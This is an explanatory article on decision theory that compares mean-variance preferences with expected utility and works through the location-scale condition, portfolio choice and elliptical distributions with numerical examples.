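# Mean-variance preferences and expected utility: when they agree and what they predict

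## What do expected utility and mean-variance preferences each say?

People often make decisions whose results depend on chance, such as how much to invest in shares, whether to insure a house, or how much to plant before learning the harvest price. Economists describe such decisions mainly in two ways. Under expected utility theory, a decision maker assigns a number, called utility, to every level of final wealth and picks the option with the highest average utility. Someone with mean-variance preferences considers only each option's average outcome and the spread of outcomes around it. Expected utility is the usual standard of rational choice in economics and statistics, while finance largely uses mean and variance, as Johnstone and Lindley (2013) describe in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*. The two methods often lead to the same choice, but some of their disagreements are hard to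 defend.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

A risky prospect is a list of possible levels of final wealth, with a probability for each. Suppose a person with wealth 100 accepts a coin toss that costs 36 on tails and pays 44 on heads. Final wealth y is 64 or 144, each with probability ½. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is μ = ½·64 + ½·144 = 104. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. Both outcomes are 40 away from the mean, so σ² = 1,600, and the standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, is 40.

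Anyone who cared only about the mean would take the toss, since its mean of 104 is greater than 100. An expected utility maximiser converts each outcome y into utility u(y) and then averages the utilities. With u(y) = √y, the two outcomes have utilities 8 and 12, so expected utility is 10. Keeping 100 also gives utility 10, so this person is indifferent. The certainty equivalent of a prospect is the sure amount that is as good as the prospect, here 100. The risk premium is the mean minus the certainty equivalent, here 4.

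The case for averaging utilities rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Its axioms are that a person can rank all prospects and that the ranking is transitive, has no sudden jumps and satisfies independence. Independence means that someone indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between a lottery over A and C and the same lottery with B in place of A. Anyone who obeys these axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some function u. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves every choice unchanged.

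In expected utility theory, a person is risk averse if their utility function u is concave, meaning that each further unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. If u is the square root of wealth, for example, someone who has 100 gains 2 units of utility by winning 44 and loses 2 by losing only 36. Economists commonly interpret this curvature as describing how much people value extra money. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that it combines the diminishing value of money with a separate attitude towards risk itself. Their argument would change how u is interpreted, but not the calculations.

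How concave is a given u? The second derivative u'' will not serve as a measure, because it changes when u is multiplied by a constant. Dividing by u' removes the problem and gives absolute risk aversion:

r(y) = −u''(y)/u'(y).

The economist Miles Kimball dates the link between concavity and risk aversion to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, but credits this measure to John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow in the 1960s. A short expansion shows why it is the right one. The risk premium π solves u(μ − π) = E[u(y)]. For a small risk, the left side is about u(μ) − π·u'(μ) and the right side about u(μ) + ½σ²·u''(μ). Equating them gives

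π ≈ ½σ²·r(μ).

If u(y) = √y, then r(y) = 1/(2y). At the mean of 104, the formula gives a premium of about 3.85, close to the exact 4 even though the risk in the coin toss is not especially small.

Absolute risk aversion falls with wealth in this example, so a richer person should mind the same toss less. Someone with wealth 397 would end up with 361 or 441, whose utilities are 19 and 21. The certainty equivalent is 400, so this person accepts, and the premium is 1 instead of 4. Pratt proved the general result that if absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, so does the premium for a given lottery. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) restate it in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*.

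Pratt's 1964 paper, reprinted as *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1992), also considers risks as a proportion of total assets. The corresponding measure is relative risk aversion, y·r(y), which for √y equals ½ at every level of wealth. Multiplying every amount of money in the example by four makes wealth 400 and the outcomes of the toss 256 and 576. The utilities are 16 and 24 and the certainty equivalent is 400, so the person is again indifferent. The premium is 16, the same fraction of wealth as before.

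### Mean-variance preferences

A decision maker with mean-variance preferences ranks prospects by a two-moment function V(σ, μ). It rises with the mean and, for a person who dislikes risk, falls with the standard deviation. A common example is

V(σ, μ) = μ − (k/2)σ²,

where the positive number k sets the penalty on variance. Take k = 0.005, the absolute risk aversion of √y at wealth 100. The coin toss then scores 104 − 0.0025·1,600 = 100, so this person too is indifferent between tossing and keeping 100.

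An indifference curve joins all the pairs (σ, μ) that have the same value of V. By convention σ runs along the horizontal axis and μ up the vertical one. The curve through the coin toss is μ = 100 + 0.0025σ². It starts at 100 on the vertical axis, which is the certainty equivalent, and bends upward through the point (40, 104). Its slope is the extra mean needed to compensate for a small rise in σ. Along the curve V stays constant, so V_σ·dσ + V_μ·dμ = 0, where the subscripts mark partial derivatives, and therefore

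S(σ, μ) = dμ/dσ = −V_σ/V_μ.

In the example, V_μ = 1 and V_σ = −kσ, so S = kσ, or 0.2 at the coin toss. If σ went from 40 to 41, the mean would have to rise by about 0.2 to keep this person equally well off. S for V corresponds to risk aversion for u. A steeper curve means the person demands more for bearing risk.

The approach entered economics through the choice of investments. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, began by rejecting the rule that an investor should maximise expected return. Under that rule, no diversified portfolio is better than every undiversified one, yet sensible investors do diversify. Consider two uncorrelated shares, each with a mean return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Splitting the money equally between them keeps the mean at 8 but halves the variance from 400 to 200, which lowers the standard deviation to about 14. An investor who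 dislikes variance therefore prefers the split. In Markowitz's example, money spread over sixty railway securities is less well diversified than the same sum spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. Firms in one industry tend to do badly together, so their returns have high covariances, which raise the variance of the portfolio.

Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other offers a higher mean without more variance, or less variance without a lower mean. His treatment was unusually mathematical for its time. *The Birth of Portfolio Theory* (2024) relays a remark by Campbell Harvey that Markowitz's article had more than twenty equations, while the other five articles in that issue of the *Journal of Finance* had none. Bruno de Finetti had already published a mean-variance model in Italian in 1940, and Markowitz later drew attention to it.

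Tobin (1958), in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, supplied the diagram to explain why anyone holds cash when government bonds pay interest. Bonds are risky because their prices move. If an investor puts a share A of a portfolio into bonds with interest rate i, and the expected capital gain is zero, the portfolio has a mean return of A·i and a standard deviation of A times that of the bonds. As A varies, these pairs trace a straight line from the origin. The investor picks the point where the line touches the highest indifference curve, and for many risk averters that point is a mix of cash and bonds. Tobin also warned that such indifference curves "do not necessarily exist", because an investor's preferences may not depend on two parameters alone.

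Much of the appeal of mean-variance preferences is that an investor needs only means, variances and covariances to compare portfolios, whereas expected utility requires the whole joint distribution of returns and a utility function. The algebra is also short. If the available prospects lie on a line μ = μ₀ + λσ, a person who maximizes μ − (k/2)σ² chooses σ = λ/k, where the slope of their indifference curve, kσ, equals λ. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), Markowitz conceded that many academics preferred expected utility and observed that mean-variance analysis merely gives "the wrong answer at low cost" if it is inadequate.

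### Dominance and mean-preserving spreads

How wrong can the answer be? Two comparisons between prospects help, because they do not depend on the details of anyone's utility function.

A prospect X has first-order dominance over Y if, for every level of wealth α, the chance of ending above α is at least as high under X, and for some α it is higher. Everyone who prefers more wealth to less then prefers X. For a smooth u, integration by parts gives

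E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u'(α)·[P(X > α) − P(Y > α)] dα,

and when u' is positive the right side is positive. The converse holds as well: if Y offers the better chance of passing some level α, a person whose utility climbs steeply enough at α prefers Y. For this reason *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) defines first-order dominance directly as the order that the class of increasing functions generates.

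A mean-preserving spread increases risk without changing the mean, by moving probability from the middle of a distribution to the tails. In the coin-toss example, replacing the outcome 144 with a further toss between 124 and 164 keeps the mean at 104 but raises the variance from 1,600 to 1,800. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) proved in *Increasing Risk* that three definitions of "Y is riskier than X" are equivalent: Y can be reached from X by such spreads, at least in the limit; Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever value X takes; and every person with a concave u likes X at least as much as Y. The third condition follows from the second because, for a concave u, the average utility of x plus zero-mean noise cannot exceed u(x).

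Every genuine mean-preserving spread raises the variance, but one prospect can have the same mean as another and a higher variance without being a spread of it. The last prospect below is an example.

| Final wealth | Mean | Variance | Certainty equivalent for u = √y | Score μ − 0.0025σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 or 144, each with probability ½ | 104 | 1,600 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 64 with probability ½; 124 or 164, each with probability ¼ | 104 | 1,800 | 99.71 | 99.50 |
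| 81 with probability 0.8; 196 with probability 0.2 | 104 | 2,116 | 100.00 | 98.71 |

Someone with square-root utility is indifferent between the original toss and an alternative that pays 81 or 196, although the alternative's variance is about a third higher. Someone with u(y) = ln y, who is more risk averse at every level of wealth, strictly prefers the alternative. Their certainty equivalents are 96.00 for the toss and 96.66 for the alternative. The alternative's extra variance comes from a rare large gain, and its worst outcome is 81 instead of 64. Because the means are equal, no function V that falls with σ can reproduce that choice. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that for every concave u other than a quadratic one, ranking by variance conflicts with ranking by expected utility for some prospects with equal means.

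### The free ticket

The conflict is starker when one option dominates the other. Suppose someone is offered a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.1·10² − 1² = 9. Under the rule μ − σ²/2, in which k = 1, the ticket scores 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. Having no ticket scores 0, so a person who follows the rule turns it down. Initial wealth makes no difference, since it adds the same amount to both scores. But every expected utility maximiser who prefers more to less accepts the ticket, because it can only leave them as well off or richer. For any increasing u and any wealth w, 0.9·u(w) + 0.1·u(w + 10) exceeds u(w).

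The fault is that the rule penalizes payoffs far above the mean. If the payoff y in a state of probability p rises by a small amount ε, the mean rises by pε and the variance by about 2pε(y − μ), so the score changes by about pε·[1 − k(y − μ)]. Once a payoff is more than 1/k above the mean, increasing it lowers the score. With k = 1 the threshold is 1, and the prize of 10 is 9 above the mean. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of a prize z scores 0.1z − 0.045z², which peaks at a prize of about 1.11 and is negative above about 2.22.

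A smaller k raises the threshold but doesn't remove the problem. At k = 0.005, the coin toss avoids it because the better outcome is 40 above the mean, below the threshold of 200. But a free one-in-ten chance of 2,000 has mean 200 and variance 360,000, so it scores −700, lower than the 0 for getting nothing.

The prizes need not be improbable, either. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues with four equally likely states. One prospect pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. Under the rule μ − σ², the first scores 1.25 and the second about 0.56, so the first prospect ranks higher even though it never pays more than the second and pays less in one state. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean‐Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci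 and colleagues, 2009) calls mean-variance preferences "not economically meaningful" where this happens.

The Sharpe ratio, the ratio of mean to standard deviation used in fund management, can also fall when a gamble improves. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, compare equally likely gains of −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 with gains of −0.3, 0.6 and 2.4. Doubling the best gain lowers the ratio from about 0.81 to 0.80. Karl Borch made a broader objection in 1969, with a construction meant to show that mean-variance indifference curves cannot exist.

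Markowitz had already limited the claim in 1952 by recommending the rule more for investment than for speculation. A person whose ranking rises with the mean and falls with the variance never accepts an actuarially fair bet (one with an expected gain of zero). Someone who also cares about the third moment, which measures lopsidedness, accepts some fair bets. The free ticket is very lopsided, unlike many portfolios.

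These examples rule out agreement over all conceivable prospects. Meyer (1987) concludes that two-moment models match expected utility only if either the prospects on offer or the decision maker's preferences are restricted. Sinn (1990) points out that any utility function will do when all the available prospects share one shape (the location-scale condition), which is far looser than the quadratic utility or normal distributions that many economists have thought necessary. Tobin thought that critics of the mean-variance model "owe us more than demonstrations that it rests on restrictive assumptions", and asked them for results about behaviour of the kind the simpler model delivers. The remaining questions are when the two rankings agree and what they predict about the risks people choose as wealth, expected returns and the other risks they bear change.

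## When can a function of mean and variance replace expected utility?

Expected utility and a function of mean and variance can rank prospects alike only if any two available prospects with the same mean and variance also have the same expected utility. Economists traditionally ensured this by assuming quadratic utility or normal distributions. Meyer (1987), in *Two-moment Decision Models and Expected Utility Maximization*, criticized both assumptions on theoretical or empirical grounds and identified another restriction that many economic models already satisfy.

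### Quadratic utility

Suppose that u(y) = y − by²/2, where b is positive. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so E[y²] = μ² + σ², and expected utility is

E[y − by²/2] = μ − (b/2)(μ² + σ²).

Nothing about the distribution matters here except its mean and variance. Completing the square gives an equivalent form:

E[u(y)] = 1/(2b) − (b/2)·[σ² + (1/b − μ)²].

The expression in square brackets is the squared distance between (σ, μ) and (0, 1/b). A prospect is therefore better the closer it lies to (0, 1/b), and the indifference curves are arcs of circles centered on that point.

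One defect is satiation. Marginal utility, 1 − by, falls to zero at y = 1/b, and beyond that level extra money makes the person worse off. The other is that absolute risk aversion, b/(1 − by), rises with wealth up to the satiation point. If b = 1/300, absolute risk aversion is 0.005 at wealth 100, and the risk premium for the earlier coin toss, which loses 36 or wins 44, nearly doubles from about 4.04 at wealth 100 to 8 at wealth 200. McCulloch (2008), in *Mean-Scale Indifference Curves*, points out that investors would therefore put less money into risky assets as they grew richer, and considers this worse than satiation, which need not matter much if most of the probability lies below 1/b.

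Tobin dealt with satiation by excluding returns beyond the point where marginal utility turns negative. As Johnstone and Lindley point out, every possible payoff must stay below that point, not just the mean. With b = 1/300, the point is 300. Equal chances of 100 and 220 have a mean of 160, and equal chances of 100 and 380 have a mean of 240, so both means are below 300. But 220 and 380 are equally far from 300 and so have the same utility. The person is therefore indifferent between the two prospects, although the second dominates the first. Excluding high payoffs is awkward in practice, because they are often what makes a decision worth analysing.

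### Why no other utility function works for all prospects

In 1977 David Baron proved that quadratic utility is necessary as well as sufficient when the prospects are unrestricted. A short argument shows why. For any wealth y and any step h, compare two prospects:

- A pays y + h with probability ¾ and y + 3h with probability ¼.
- B pays y with probability ¼ and y + 2h with probability ¾.

Both have mean y + 1.5h and variance 0.75h², so a mean-variance decision maker is indifferent between them. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent only if

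u(y + 3h) − 3u(y + 2h) + 3u(y + h) − u(y) = 0.

Dividing by h³ and letting h shrink towards zero gives u'''(y) = 0. If that holds at every y, u is quadratic, or linear as a special case.

With y = h = 40, prospect A pays 80 or 160 and prospect B pays 40 or 120. Both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 34.6, so any function of mean and variance gives them the same value. Under logarithmic utility, however, the certainty equivalent is 95.14 for A and 91.18 for B.

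Johnstone and Lindley derive the quadratic case in another way, from the independence axiom. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure 100 and a prospect with mean 104 and standard deviation 40. By independence, a fair lottery between the two must be just as good. Its mean is 102 and its variance is 804, which is half of 1,600 plus 4 because the two means differ. As the odds of the lottery vary, the pairs (σ, μ) trace an arc of a circle centred, in this example, at a mean of 302, and the indifference curve must follow that arc. Under the rule μ − 0.0025σ², the fair lottery scores 99.99 instead of 100, so the rule violates independence when applied to all prospects, though only slightly in this case.

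Baron also used his result to answer Borch's claim that mean-variance indifference curves cannot exist. Borch took two supposedly equally good points (σ, μ) and constructed a two-payoff prospect for each. The prospects have the same probabilities and differ in only one payoff. In an example from Johnstone and Lindley, one ticket pays −5 or 25 and another pays −5 or 45, each with equal chances. The first has mean 10 and variance 225, the second has mean 20 and variance 625, and nobody who wants more money is indifferent between them. Baron replied that a ranking over all prospects by mean and variance implies quadratic utility, and that a quadratic maximiser is indifferent between two such tickets only if the larger payoff lies beyond satiation. The prospects with 220 and 380 above are such a pair. If the decision maker's options exclude payoffs beyond 1/b, Borch's counterexamples disappear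 and the circular indifference curves are valid.

### Normal distributions and exponential utility

The alternative is to restrict the prospects rather than the utility function. If every prospect has a normal distribution (a bell curve), its mean and standard deviation determine all its probabilities and therefore its expected utility.

The best-known formula combines normal risk with exponential utility, u(y) = −e^(−ky), for which absolute risk aversion equals k at every level of wealth. Computing E[e^(−ky)] means integrating e^(−ky) against a density proportional to exp[−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)]. The two exponents add up to

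−ky − (y − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(y − μ + kσ²)²/(2σ²) − kμ + k²σ²/2.

The first term on the right belongs to another normal density, with mean μ − kσ², and that density integrates to one. The remaining terms do not involve y. Therefore

E[u(y)] = −exp[−k(μ − kσ²/2)].

This is the utility of a sure amount μ − (k/2)σ², so that amount is the certainty equivalent. The rule that implied rejecting a free lottery ticket therefore ranks risks exactly as expected utility does for a person with constant absolute risk aversion who faces only normally distributed risks. The lottery ticket's payoff is not normally distributed, so the conflict does not arise here. Pratt's approximation π ≈ ½σ²·r(μ) also becomes exact.

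Assuming normality also causes problems. A normal distribution gives some probability to losses of any size, whereas a shareholder can lose no more than the sum invested. A lottery between two different normal prospects is also usually not normal, and Johnstone and Lindley object that anyone can create such a lottery by tossing a coin. Chipman and Baron had earlier defended the assumption by pointing out that investors can divide their money between assets, and that a portfolio of jointly normal assets is itself normal. Because their utility is concave, risk-averse investors prefer holding half of each asset to tossing a coin to decide which one to hold in full, so they have no reason to randomise if they can diversify.

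### Why two parameters are not enough

The normal distribution seems to work because two numbers describe it completely. Tobin therefore held that any "two-parameter family" of distributions, such as the uniform, would justify indifference curves in mean and standard deviation.

Rothschild and Stiglitz objected that the phrase "two-parameter family" permits almost anything. It covers any rule that assigns a distribution to each pair of numbers, even if the distribution's shape changes arbitrarily with the numbers. They constructed a family in which some risk-averse people gain from more variance at the same mean. Each member with mean 2 has a value of t from 1 to 3, with half of its probability spread evenly between 2 − t and t and the other half spread evenly between t and 6 − t.

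Setting t = 2 gives an even spread between 0 and 4, with variance 1.33. Setting t = 1.5 puts half the probability between 0.5 and 1.5 and half between 1.5 and 4.5, which raises the variance to 1.42. Someone with logarithmic utility prefers the second prospect, with a certainty equivalent of 1.66 against 1.47 for the first. Its worst outcome is 0.5, while the first prospect can leave the person with almost nothing. But a risk averter whose utility rises in a straight line up to 4 and is flat beyond it prefers the even spread. Even where the mean and variance identify a prospect within this family, a two-moment function for the logarithmic person would have to rise with σ over part of its range.

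Having only two parameters can therefore guarantee that a function of mean and variance exists, but not that the function is well behaved. Lognormal distributions of wealth, another two-parameter family, have related problems.

### The location-scale condition

A stronger condition removes the trouble. Every available prospect must have the same distribution as

μ + σX,

where X is one fixed random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is not negative. The number μ shifts the distribution and σ stretches it, but its shape stays the same. Guo, Wagener and colleagues (2017), in *The two-moment decision model with additive risks*, call X the seed variable.

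The proof that the condition suffices takes one line. Expected utility depends only on a prospect's distribution, so a prospect Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ has

E[u(Y)] = E[u(μ + σX)] = V(σ, μ).

The utility function and the distribution of X are the same for all the prospects, so only μ and σ can vary.

This argument does not depend on the form of u or the shape of X. For example, u may be logarithmic or exponential, and X may be skewed, have several peaks or take only two values. Meyer and Robison (1986), in *A Consistency Condition for Expected Utility and Mean Variance Analysis*, stress that the condition concerns how the prospects relate to one another and does not require any particular type of distribution. Normal prospects satisfy it, as do uniform prospects and any family formed by shifting and stretching any one distribution.

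The perverse liking for variance in Rothschild and Stiglitz's example cannot occur under this condition. Take σ smaller than σ' and write θ = σ/σ'. Then μ + σX is a weighted average of μ + σ'X and the sure amount μ, with weights θ and 1 − θ. If u is concave,

V(σ, μ) ≥ θ·V(σ', μ) + (1 − θ)·u(μ) ≥ V(σ', μ).

The last step holds because a risk averter likes the sure amount μ at least as much as a risky prospect with mean μ, and never prefers more spread at the same mean.

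Nor can V reject a dominant prospect, since V is expected utility in another notation. The free ticket illustrates the point. All tickets that pay a prize z with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing, share one seed variable, which is 3 with probability 0.1 and −⅓ with probability 0.9. For logarithmic utility this seed gives

V(σ, μ) = 0.1·ln(μ + 3σ) + 0.9·ln(μ − σ/3).

A person with wealth w who accepts the ticket has mean w + 0.1z and standard deviation 0.3z. Substituting these gives 0.1·ln(w + z) + 0.9·ln w, which always rises with the prize z. A function of mean and standard deviation can therefore value the ticket correctly. The rule μ − σ²/2 fails because it is the wrong function for prospects of this shape.

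V does depend on the shape of the distribution, as the next table shows for exponential utility. Every prospect in the table has mean 104 and standard deviation 40.

| Shape of the prospect | Certainty equivalent, k = 0.005 | Certainty equivalent, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin: 64 or 144 | 100.03 | 77.50 |
| Uniform | 100.02 | 73.45 |
| Normal | 100.00 | 64.00 |

The shape of the distribution hardly matters to a mildly risk-averse person, but someone ten times as risk averse values the normal prospect at 13.50 less than the coin toss, because it can turn out far worse than 64. Knowing u is therefore not enough to draw the indifference curves. The same person has one set of curves for coin tosses and another for normal risks, and neither set can be used to compare a coin toss with a normal risk.

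Sinn (1990), in *Expected Utility, μ-σ Preferences, and Linear Distribution Classes*, adds the condition that the mean, the standard deviation and the expected utility must all exist. Expected logarithmic utility does not exist for a normal prospect, because the logarithm is undefined for negative wealth and a normal prospect always carries some chance of negative wealth. Exponential utility is defined for negative wealth, but its expectation is minus infinity for a Student t distribution, which has a higher chance of extreme losses than the normal. However, McCulloch observes that the variance need not be finite. As long as expected utility exists, the ranking still depends on two numbers, though σ then measures only scale and is no longer a standard deviation.

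### Recognising the condition in a model

Checking a model against the definition could be laborious, since it refers to the distribution of every available prospect. Meyer, in *Two Moment Decision Models and Expected Utility Maximization*, a follow-up for agricultural economists with nearly the same title as the 1987 article, supplies a quick test. The condition holds if the outcome depends on exactly one random parameter x and is linear in it, so that

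outcome = a + b·x.

The person's choices may affect a and b in any way, as long as b does not change sign. The outcome is linear in x if its derivative with respect to x does not depend on x.

An insurance policy that pays a fixed share of a loss passes the test, because the policyholder's wealth is linear in the loss. A policy with a deductible fails because the policyholder bears losses only up to the deductible, so changing the deductible changes the shape of the distribution of wealth. A change of variable sometimes helps. The outcome a + b·ln x is linear in ln x, though not in x, so ln x can serve as the random parameter. Two random quantities can also count as one if they always enter in the same combination. For example, a farmer's revenue is acreage times price times yield. Price and yield may both be uncertain, but revenue is linear in their product, which is a single random variable.

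Tobin's investor, who divides money between one safe and one risky asset, is the classic case. Let initial wealth be w, the safe interest rate i, the random return on the risky asset R, and the amount in the risky asset q. Final wealth is

y = w(1 + i) + q(R − i).

R is the only random quantity, and the derivative of y with respect to R is q, which does not contain R. The seed variable is therefore the standardised return, X = (R − E[R])/sd(R), where sd(R) is the standard deviation of R. Final wealth has mean w(1 + i) + q(E[R] − i) and standard deviation q·sd(R). Eliminating q gives the line of available choices:

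μ = w(1 + i) + σ·(E[R] − i)/sd(R).

This holds for any distribution of R with a finite variance and any utility function whose expectation exists, provided that q is not negative. A short seller of the risky asset gains when R falls, which reverses the distribution, so short positions belong to the same family only if the distribution of R is symmetric.

The competitive firm that sells its output at a random price also satisfies the condition. Meyer and Robison use this to explain why Sandmo, working with expected utility, and Hawawini, working with mean and variance, proved the same theorems about such a firm. Sinn states that most published expected utility models satisfy the condition. That is good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about the world, where people face many risks at once. With two risky assets, for example, the shape of the portfolio's distribution generally changes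 with the proportions held. In finance, the standard ways to make mean-variance analysis agree exactly with expected utility are still to assume quadratic utility or special joint distributions, although Whelan (2026) derives a portfolio proportional to Markowitz's from an approximation around risk-free wealth.

### Who discovered the condition?

Tobin's 1958 article already contains the argument. Tobin wrote of two-parameter families in general, but his calculation replaces the return with μ + σz and keeps the density of z fixed, which is valid only for a location-scale family. In 1970 Rothschild and Stiglitz stated this restriction explicitly, writing that Tobin's proof covers only distributions F and G with F(x) = G(ax + b) for some positive a. They called the known restrictions "very severe" and did not develop this one.

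Sinn (1983), in *Economic Decisions under Uncertainty*, took the idea much further by deriving the properties of the indifference curves for arbitrary utility functions. The book is the English translation of a doctoral thesis that Sinn submitted in 1977. Meyer had a version of the 1987 article by 1985, and its publication in the *American Economic Review* brought the condition to a wide audience. The same journal published a comment by Sinn and a reply by Meyer in 1989. In the follow-up, Meyer credits both Sinn's book and the earlier remark by Rothschild and Stiglitz. The basic idea came from Tobin and from Rothschild and Stiglitz, and Sinn and then Meyer developed it into a usable theory.

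### A running example: logarithmic utility and a fair coin

A simple case makes the function V explicit. Let u(y) = ln y, and let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability. X has mean 0 and variance 1, as a seed variable should. The prospect μ + σX pays either μ + σ or μ − σ, so

V(σ, μ) = ½·ln(μ + σ) + ½·ln(μ − σ) = ½·ln(μ² − σ²).

The formula requires σ to be smaller than μ, since otherwise wealth would be zero or negative in the worse outcome. The certainty equivalent is √(μ² − σ²). For the coin toss between 64 and 144, this is √(10,816 − 1,600) = 96, as before.

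The indifference curve for a certainty equivalent of c is the hyperbola μ² − σ² = c². It leaves the vertical axis at c, flat at first, and then steepens towards the line μ = σ without ever touching it. The partial derivatives are V_μ = μ/(μ² − σ²) and V_σ = −σ/(μ² − σ²), and the slope is

S(σ, μ) = −V_σ/V_μ = σ/μ.

At the coin toss S is 40/104, or about 0.38, nearly twice the 0.2 under the rule μ − 0.0025σ².

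We can test the argument on Tobin's portfolio. An investor has wealth 100, the safe rate is 2 per cent, and the risky asset gains 38 per cent or loses 22 per cent with equal chances. Its mean return is 8 per cent and its standard deviation 30 per cent, so the available choices lie on the line μ = 102 + 0.2σ. At the best point, the indifference curve's slope, σ/μ, equals the line's slope, 0.2. Solving the two equations gives σ = 21.25 and μ = 106.25. The investor therefore puts σ/0.3, or about 70.83, in the risky asset.

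Expected utility leads to the same answer without any reference to means or variances. An investor who puts q into the risky asset ends with 102 + 0.36q or 102 − 0.24q. Setting the derivative of the average logarithm to zero gives

0.36/(102 + 0.36q) = 0.24/(102 − 0.24q),

and the solution is again q ≈ 70.83, with final wealth of 127.50 or 85.

The agreement does not extend beyond this family. For the earlier prospect that pays 81 or 196, the formula √(μ² − σ²) gives 93.27 instead of the correct 96.66, because the two payoffs are not equally likely.

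## Does the agreement survive several sources of risk?

Investing more in a single risky asset only stretches the distribution of final wealth, but changing the mix of two risky assets usually changes its shape as well, in which case the location-scale condition fails.

Take a person with wealth 2 and logarithmic utility. One prospect is a single coin flip that wins or loses 0.707 (that is, 1/√2). The other is half of each of two independent flips that win or lose 1. Both have mean 2 and variance 0.5. The single flip leaves the person with 1.293 or 2.707. The two half-flips leave 1 or 3, each with probability ¼, or 2 with probability ½. The certainty equivalents are

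√(1.293 × 2.707) ≈ 1.871 and (1 × 2 × 2 × 3)^¼ ≈ 1.861.

No function of mean and variance can reproduce this difference. To see what is missing, let the stakes on the two coins be σ₁ and σ₂. The four equally likely outcomes are μ ± σ₁ ± σ₂, and multiplying them gives the certainty equivalent c:

c⁴ = μ⁴ − 2μ²σ² + (σ₁² − σ₂²)²,

where σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² is the total variance. The last term depends on how the variance is divided between the coins. It is 0.25 for the single flip and 0 for the even split.

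The gap is small, but it can reverse a ranking. If the stakes on the two coins shrink until their total variance is 0.48, anyone with mean-variance preferences who dislikes variance prefers the two coins to the single flip. The logarithmic person still prefers the single flip, by 1.871 to 1.867. That person still benefits from diversifying, though. If they must stake a total of 1, they do better by splitting it between two coins (1.861) than by putting it all on one (1.732).

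One remedy is to keep a separate scale for every risk. Wong and Ma (2007), in *Preferences over location-scale family*, study functions V of the mean and several scales σ₁, …, σₙ, one for each seed variable. If each seed variable averages zero whatever values the others take, a risk averter's V still falls as any scale rises. But a single σ no longer measures risk, so preferences can be drawn in two dimensions only if all the scales but one stay fixed. Someone who bears a fixed second risk therefore has indifference curves for the risk they control, but needs a new set if the second risk changes.

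### Risks that always combine in the same way

Several risks can still act as one if they always enter the outcome in the same combination, as the farmer's price and yield do. If a casino sold the two coin flips only as a half-and-half bundle, the bundle would be a single random variable with three possible values. An investor who divides money between cash and one index fund also faces a single risk, however many shares the fund holds.

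Meyer's main example is the single-index model of share returns, in which the return on asset i is

rᵢ = θ + βᵢ(r_m − θ) + eᵢ.

Here θ is the riskless rate, r_m the return on the whole market and βᵢ the asset's sensitivity to the market. The term eᵢ is the asset's own risk, which averages zero and is independent of the market and of the other assets' own risks. Meyer adds the assumption that δᵢ = eᵢ/βᵢ has the same distribution for every asset. Then

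rᵢ = θ + βᵢ(r_m − θ + δᵢ),

and the expression in brackets has the same distribution for all assets, so their returns differ only in location and scale.

The added assumption is strict, since an asset with twice the beta must have exactly twice the specific risk. It also covers only the choice of a single asset from a list. Meyer extends the conclusion to portfolios, but mixing assets cancels some of their specific risk and none of the market risk. An even split between two assets with a beta of 1 returns r_m + (δ₁ + δ₂)/2, and its specific risk has half the variance of either asset's alone. The shape of the return distribution therefore generally changes, unless all the components are normal.

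### Elliptical distributions

When an investor can mix assets freely, the agreement requires a condition on the assets' joint distribution. Frøseth (2026), in *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation*, justifies mean-variance analysis by assuming that returns equal their means plus a fixed matrix times any standardised random vector. This assumption is too weak. Two independent coin flips satisfy it, yet portfolios of the two can have the same mean and variance but different distributions. Frøseth also names a class of joint distributions that is sufficient, the elliptical distributions.

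Two risks have a spherical joint distribution if their payoffs behave like the coordinates of the tip of a randomly spun pointer. The pointer is equally likely to stop in any direction, and its length is random and independent of the direction. A portfolio's payoff is then a constant times the tip's position along some line through the centre, and this position has the same distribution along every line. Stretching, tilting and shifting the plane produces an elliptical distribution, in which the risks can have different means and variances and can be correlated.

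The algebra works for any number of risks. Framstad (2011), in *Portfolio Separation with α-symmetric and Pseudo-isotropic Distributions*, gives the standard representation of a vector R of elliptical returns:

R = m + ρAU.

U is a random direction, ρ is a random length independent of U, A is a fixed matrix and m is the vector of means. If an investor holds the amounts q, the payoff is q·m + ρ(Aᵀq)·U. Rotating U does not change its distribution, so only the length of the vector Aᵀq matters, and the payoff has the same distribution as

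q·m + |Aᵀq|·ρU₁,

where U₁ is the first coordinate of U. The random part, ρU₁, does not depend on q. Dividing it by its standard deviation gives the seed variable, and |Aᵀq| is proportional to the portfolio's standard deviation. Every portfolio therefore belongs to one location-scale family.

Suppose instead that the two payoffs are the coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius √2 around zero. Like the two coin flips, they are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with wealth 2 can again hold 0.707 of the first risk or half of each. Both choices now give final wealth the same distribution, between 1 and 3, so both have the certainty equivalent (2 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.866. The example also shows that elliptical payoffs, unlike normal ones, can be bounded.

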